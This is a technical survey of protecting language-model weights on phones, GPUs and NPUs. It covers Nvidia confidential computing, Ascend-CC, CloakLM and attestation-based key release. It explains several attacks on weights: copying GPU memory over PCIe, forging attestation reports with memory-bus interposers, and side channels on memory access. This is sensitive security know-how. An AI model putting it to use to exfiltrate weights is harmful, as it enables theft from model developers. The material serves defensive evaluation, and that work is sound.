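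However, Mao and colleagues ran these tests on a laptop with an Intel SGX enclave and an Nvidia graphics card, not on a phone. Unlike SGX, TrustZone doesn't encrypt its memory, so someone who tapped a phone's DRAM could read the masks or the original weights while the TEE was using them. The masks may also work poorly on a phone's NPU. Amulet relies on floating-point numbers to make the masks cancel out almost exactly, but the NPU in FlexServe multiplies 8-bit integers, and rounding the masked values to 8 bits could cause much larger errors.

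## Data-centre accelerators: hiding weights from the host

A company that rents GPUs to run its language model puts the weights on a machine that a cloud operator administers. The operator controls the host (the server's CPU, main memory, operating system and hypervisor), and its staff can open the case. The company may want to protect the weights from these staff, or from an attacker who has taken over one of their accounts.

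### What the host can read on an ordinary server

The weights pass through the host's main memory in plaintext on their way to the GPU, and the host can still reach them afterwards. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an independent analysis of Nvidia's protections, explains that a host administrator can normally read and change the GPU's memory and control registers through address ranges mapped to the card.

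TunnelS, an attack that Jain and colleagues used to test CloakLM, copies GPU memory over PCIe with a modified driver while the model keeps running. The copying needn't disturb the service, because inference leaves most of the connection idle. Jain and colleagues measured peak traffic of 6 GB/s on a link that can carry 32 GB/s, reached only while the weights were loading. Copying 48 GB took about 45 seconds. The attacker must then rebuild the model from the raw bytes, as with any memory image.

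### Shutting the host out

Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with the Hopper-generation H100 and kept it in the Blackwell generation. The feature depends on a TEE in the CPU, such as AMD's SEV or Intel's TDX, which runs the customer's software in a confidential virtual machine with encrypted memory.

According to Gu and colleagues and an article on the Hopper design in ACM Queue, the protection extends to the GPU like this:

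1. The GPU starts in confidential mode with firmware that Nvidia has signed, and sets aside a protected region of its memory. A firewall blocks the host from this region and from most control registers. Another blocks GPUs connected by NVLink, Nvidia's direct link between GPUs.
2. The driver in the virtual machine and a processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive session keys from it. The H100 uses 44 keys, so that transfers in different directions, for example, don't share one.
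3. The virtual machine obtains a signed report on the state of the GPU and checks it.
4. To send data, the virtual machine encrypts them with a session key and puts them in a staging buffer in ordinary main memory. The GPU fetches the ciphertext from there and decrypts it into the protected region.
5. When the customer has finished, the GPU deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can see it again.

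The staging buffer is needed because devices can't directly access the virtual machine's encrypted memory. Nvidia's white paper on the two GPU generations also lists a direct route, where hardware encrypts the PCIe traffic.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall on an H100 by reading the whole 16 MB address range of the control registers, as a malicious host might. The share of reads that returned a nonzero value fell from 7.94 percent with confidential computing off to 0.02 percent with it on, or 1,042 of about 4.2 million reads. Nvidia doesn't publish what most of its registers do, so outsiders can't easily tell whether leaving these readable is harmless.

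The researchers also intercepted the traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. The driver's commands to the GPU were encrypted, but most of the accompanying data, such as positions in the command queue, was not. A host could use the unencrypted data to follow the commands, and perhaps to repeat, reorder or drop some. It could also infer the size of large transfers from how long they took.

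None of these findings exposed weights. However, Gu and colleagues couldn't assess the path that ordinary GPU programs use, which probably carries the weights, because Nvidia's software for it is closed-source.

The virtual machine has to be trustworthy too. It holds the weights before they go to the GPU, which it fully controls, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine can take the model without attacking the GPU.

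### Attestation and the release of the key

Attestation gives the model's owner evidence that a machine's protection is on, so the owner doesn't have to rely on the operator's claim before sending a decryption key. During manufacture, Nvidia gives each GPU a private signing key that software and firmware can't read. The GPU derives a second key from it to sign reports about itself.

Each report contains 64 records with measurements, which are hashes of the firmware and settings. The verifier checks that the certificates lead back to Nvidia and that Nvidia hasn't revoked them, then compares the measurements with a published list of correct values. These checks reject imitation GPUs, which have no valid key, and real GPUs with altered firmware, whose measurements don't match the list. The CPU supplies a similar report about the virtual machine.

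Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes an arrangement in which the weights arrive encrypted. A server called a key broker checks the reports and releases the key into the virtual machine's protected memory. This usually happens once, at startup, so it doesn't slow individual requests, but it can't detect an attacker who later breaks into the virtual machine through a bug in the serving software. Nvidia excludes that risk from its guarantees.

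Who controls the virtual machine matters as much as who controls the host. If a hospital runs a developer's secret model in its own confidential virtual machine, the hospital could read the weights as soon as the virtual machine receives the decryption key. The developer therefore has to release the key only to a virtual machine running approved software that won't let the hospital export the weights.

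OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in TEEs, published an open standard for such conditions in September 2026, the Weight Custody Manifest. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes how it works:

1. The software that needs the weights asks the key broker for a challenge, a value that is valid only once. This prevents an attacker from reusing an old report.
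2. The CPU, and the GPU if the developer requires it, produce attestation evidence. The evidence ties the challenge to a measurement of the running software and to a transport key for this launch.
3. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness.
4. If everything meets the developer's conditions, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only this workload can open it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

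The developer can also withdraw access later, which can prevent further releases of the key but can't recover weights that someone has already copied.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence, because it runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary program with made-up attestation reports and a placeholder key. All 91 checks in the public test suite pass, but they test the protocol's logic and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. A developer would have to repeat the exchange on the actual machines before relying on the standard.

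### Encrypted memory or controlled access

Weights sent to an H100 in encrypted form don't stay encrypted in the GPU's memory. Gu and colleagues state that code and data must be in plaintext there while the GPU works, and the ACM Queue article describes a protected region that the GPU can process at full speed. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, report that the H100 protects PCIe transfers but not the HBM. Some descriptions blur the difference between encrypting transfers and encrypting memory. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, for instance, lists memory encryption among Hopper's features.

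Published accounts conflict on whether Blackwell encrypts its HBM. Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100 adds HBM encryption. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) also describes weights as encrypted in the B200's memory. Jain and colleagues say that Blackwell, like Hopper, only controls access to the memory, because decrypting at every read would be too slow.

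None of these researchers tested whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. Chrapek and colleagues couldn't rent a B100 in confidential mode, and Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and took the security for granted. Jain and colleagues cite Gu and colleagues, who ran their experiments on the H100, a Hopper GPU. Nvidia's phrase "memory-encrypted AI workloads" doesn't settle the question either, because it describes both Hopper and Blackwell.

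| GPU | Type of memory | Weights in that memory |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | HBM in the GPU's package | Plaintext behind access controls |
| B100 and B200 (Blackwell) | HBM in the GPU's package | Disputed |
| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition (Blackwell) | DRAM outside the GPU | Encrypted, according to Nvidia |

The clearest statement is in Nvidia's release notes, which specify that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts transfers between the GPU and its external DRAM. For Vera Rubin NVL72, a newer system that joins 72 GPUs in one rack, Nvidia promises in *Confidential AI Solutions* to protect GPU memory, which could mean either method.

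Encrypting the GPU's memory hardly matters against an attacker who controls only the host's software, because the firewall blocks the read either way. It matters when the attacker has physical access. Nvidia puts the H100's chip and its 80 GB of HBM in a single package, so an attacker would have to open the package and probe tiny connections inside it. Gu and colleagues consider this difficult and likely to destroy the chip, and Nvidia's threat model excludes it. The wires to DRAM outside the package are easier to reach, which may be why Nvidia encrypts that memory on the RTX PRO 6000.

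Like the H100, other protected accelerators often rely on access controls. *SoK: Analysis of Accelerator TEE Designs* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 51 designs and found that many had no memory encryption and couldn't resist physical attacks.

### Nvidia's 98 percent

Nvidia advertises that inference with confidential computing reaches up to 98 percent of normal performance. Its published table covers only one model, a version of Qwen 3.5 with 397 billion weights, on Blackwell GPUs. Across 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5 percent, with an average of just under 4 percent. The largest loss came with short prompts and 128 simultaneous requests.

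Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran each test on the same server with protection on and off. Protection reduced performance by 1 to 3 percent on well-configured B200s, but by 30 to 40 percent with some standard software. Jain and colleagues cite an overhead of 10 to 20 percent from older work. The newer measurements suggest much of this is avoidable.

Most of the avoidable loss comes from starting GPU programs. Each start sends a command over an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. A test program that imitated text generation started 181 GPU programs per step:

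$$181 \times 12\ \mu\text{s} \approx 2.2\ \text{ms}$$

With protection on, a step took 6.4 milliseconds instead of 2.6. The extra commands accounted for more than half of the increase. When the researchers recorded the whole sequence in advance and started it with one command, the step took 2.6 milliseconds with protection and 2.5 without.

Loading the weights is slower too. The current software encrypts the data for each GPU on a single CPU core, which limits transfers to about 10 GB/s. At that rate, filling the B200's 183 GB of usable memory takes at least 18 seconds. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure startup time. The delay would matter little for a service that rarely reloads its model.

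### Ascend-CC: trusting only the accelerator

In Nvidia's design, the weights are in plaintext in the confidential virtual machine before they reach the GPU, so the CPU must be trustworthy as well. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement by modifying the firmware of the Ascend 910A, a Huawei NPU with its own HBM, so that the host handles only ciphertext.

The developer exchanges keys directly with the NPU, which proves its identity and firmware version. Inference then works as follows:

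1. The host copies the encrypted model and the customer's encrypted input into the NPU's memory.
2. The NPU locks this memory by removing the host's access from its own SMMU.
3. The NPU checks the programs and the order in which the host has asked it to run them.
4. The NPU decrypts the model and the input in place and runs the model.
5. The NPU encrypts the result with the customer's key, and only then lets the host read it.

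The host must load the model before the NPU locks the memory, because it can't write there afterwards. The NPU must lock the memory before decrypting the model, or the host could copy the plaintext.

A malicious host might also interrupt the NPU while it is removing the host's access, to try to make decryption start before the removal is complete. To prevent this, the NPU's scheduler waits for its memory manager to confirm that the lock is complete before decryption starts. Without that confirmation, the host can reach only ciphertext. Dhar and colleagues call this sequence atomic, meaning that no interruption can leave it in an unsafe intermediate state.

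The NPU keeps the decrypted weights in locked memory between requests, and must erase or re-encrypt them before giving the host access again. It also blocks anything except the encrypted result from being copied out.

The check in step 3 guards against a different attack, in which the host adds a task that copies weights into the result. The host couldn't read that result, but a dishonest customer could. The NPU therefore compares the programs, their order and their starting addresses with authenticated values from the developer and the customer. Dhar and colleagues don't describe a similar check on the addresses of the programs' data. Without one, a host working with the customer might redirect a legitimate copying task to the weights.

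Inference slowed only slightly with realistic prompts. With 2,000 input tokens, the slowdown was 0.91 percent for GPT-Neo, which has 125 million weights, and 0.028 percent for a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion. GPT-Neo ran 16 percent slower with 50 tokens and 14 percent slower with 100, because the fixed work of locking and encrypting took up a larger share of a short run.

Preparing GPT-Neo took 50 to 71 percent longer with protection than without. In one passage, Dhar and colleagues report no measurable difference for the Llama models, which is hard to reconcile with their other measurements. An 8-billion-weight model takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, so decrypting it at their fastest rate, 6.1 GB/s, would take 2.6 seconds. Removing the host's access takes 2.47 microseconds per 4 KB page, or almost 10 seconds for the whole model if the NPU handles each page separately. Loading took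 26 seconds in total, so these delays should have been measurable.

Dhar and colleagues claim that even a cloud provider with physical access can't compromise the device, because everything that enters or leaves it is encrypted. But the weights are in plaintext in the HBM during inference, so the claim holds only if nobody can probe that memory. Their design does protect the weights from attacks on the server's main memory, because the host never has them in plaintext.

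### CloakLM: making a copy hard to reassemble

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues published in June 2026, is designed to make copied weights useless, since an attacker may be able to copy them. The host that runs the model, including its operating system, hypervisor and drivers, must be trusted, so CloakLM doesn't protect against the administrator described at the start of this section. It defends against an attacker outside that host who obtains raw data from the GPU's memory or the PCIe connection, for example through another machine, another GPU or a device on the wires.

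CloakLM takes away the regular patterns that would help such an attacker rebuild the model:

- It loads the layers in random order, so their addresses no longer follow the order of the network.
- It scatters each matrix over random 2 MB pages of physical memory. The GPU's page tables still present the matrix to the model as one continuous block.
- It fills the PCIe connection with meaningless traffic, which slows down copying and makes the traffic harder to interpret.

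For Llama 3.1 8B, CloakLM cut the share of memory where consecutive addresses mapped to neighbouring physical pages from 91 to 2 percent. The researchers then copied the memory with the TunnelS method and tried to reorder the pieces, checking each attempt against a known answer from the model. They rebuilt up to 11 GB in about eight hours without CloakLM, but couldn't rebuild even 64 MB in that time with it.

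The second result depends heavily on the method. A 64 MB model fills 32 pages, which can be in

$$32! \approx 2.6 \times 10^{35}$$

different orders, far too many to try. But CloakLM doesn't change the weights inside a page. A row of 4,096 weights at 16 bits takes up 8 KB, so a page can still contain 256 complete rows in their original order. An attacker might sort pages by the statistical patterns of the weights, or compare them with a public model if the secret one is a modified version of it. Jain and colleagues don't report testing either approach.

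The test of CloakLM against PCIe snooping simulated the traffic in software, without a physical device on the wires. Without CloakLM, the simulated attacker could rebuild a small image classifier perfectly. When CloakLM shuffled the layers, the rebuilt model's accuracy fell from about 0.9 to 0.5, no better than guessing between two classes.

CloakLM added no measurable delay to ordinary inference on Nvidia L40S cards. The extra traffic lengthened loading by about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte and increased the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. That copying time is still short compared with the days or weeks a service may keep the same model loaded.

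Shuffling the pages takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU. One shuffle is enough against an attacker who makes a single copy, but an attacker who can watch for longer might learn the layout unless CloakLM repeats the shuffle. Jain and colleagues consider the overhead negligible at one shuffle per 1,000 steps of inference. But if a step takes 20 milliseconds, 1,000 steps take 20 seconds, and a 1.5-second pause adds 7.5 percent.

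The protection fails if the attacker also obtains the mapping between virtual and physical addresses. The attacker can then sort the pages back into complete matrices and only has to identify the layers. Nothing is encrypted, so the attacker needs no key. Jain and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who can read the mapping, but this exclusion may be hard to maintain. Discrete GPUs commonly keep their page tables in their own memory, so a complete copy of that memory could include the mapping.

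### Stolen attestation keys

Several research groups showed in 2025 that an attacker with physical access to a server's main memory can defeat memory encryption and attestation. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues placed a device between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory modules to record the traffic. The equipment cost less than $1,000. Two other 2025 attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, used similar devices with older DDR4 memory.

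These attacks work without breaking the AES cipher, because the processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. Someone who watches the wires can therefore recognise repeated values, and an attacker who knows enough about what the software is doing can work out secrets from them. A counter that changes with each write, as in some of the NPU designs, would avoid the repetition, but protecting such counters for a server's entire memory takes space and time.

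The most damaging secret is the key that signs the CPU's attestation reports. An attacker who has it can forge a report for a protected virtual machine that doesn't exist. A key broker that accepts the report sends the model's key to an ordinary machine, where the attacker can read the weights with normal tools. The attacker doesn't have to open the server where the developer expected the model to run.

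Chuang and colleagues showed that forged CPU reports also undermine Nvidia's confidential computing, because the protection needs a genuine virtual machine as well as a genuine GPU. An attacker can use the forged reports to pass the broker's check that a real GPU is attached to a protected virtual machine, without compromising the GPU's signing key.

The Weight Custody Manifest has the same weakness. As Help Net Security points out, a valid signature doesn't show whether an attacker has extracted the key from the hardware. Checking for revoked keys helps only after someone has discovered the theft. A developer can reduce the risk by accepting only particular machines in data centres with good physical security, but then has to trust the people who run those data centres, a trust that confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

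### Weights from memory access patterns

A privileged attacker can sometimes recover weights without reading or decrypting any memory. In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025), Spielman, Oswald and colleagues attacked a small neural network inside an Intel SGX enclave, a TEE on the CPU. The operating system can't read the enclave's memory, but it manages the page tables, so it can observe which pages the enclave uses.

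Memory page accesses reveal information about the network's activation functions, which transform each layer's results. Many of these functions need an exponential, which common software calculates using different code paths for different ranges of numbers. These paths use different pages, so the attacker can tell when a number crosses from one range into another.

Take a neuron with one input $x$, a secret weight $w$ and a secret bias $b$, a number that the neuron adds:

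$$z = wx + b$$

Suppose the software changes its path when $z$ passes −1 and again when it passes 1. By trying different inputs, the attacker finds that these changes happen at $x = -2.4$ and $x = 1.6$. This gives two equations, and therefore both secrets:

$$w = \frac{1 - (-1)}{1.6 - (-2.4)} = 0.5, \qquad b = 1 - 0.5 \times 1.6 = 0.2$$

The researchers recovered all the weights and biases in the first layer of an 11-input network with an average error of less than 1 percent, using about 20 queries per weight. For deeper layers, they recovered only some of the values, under certain conditions. The attacker has to choose the inputs as well as observe the memory accesses, so the access patterns of ordinary users wouldn't be enough.

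The method would be hard to apply to a large language model. A single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has almost 17 million weights, and recovering them at the same rate would take more than 300 million queries. Chatbot users also enter tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so they can't adjust the first layer's input in small steps. If the model runs on a GPU with its own memory, the host's page tables don't show which parts of that memory each calculation uses.

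Small models in CPU enclaves are more exposed, including the parts of a network that a partial-protection scheme keeps in the TEE. Developers can prevent the leak by writing activation functions that access the same memory for every input. Spielman and colleagues found that many popular machine-learning libraries don't do this.
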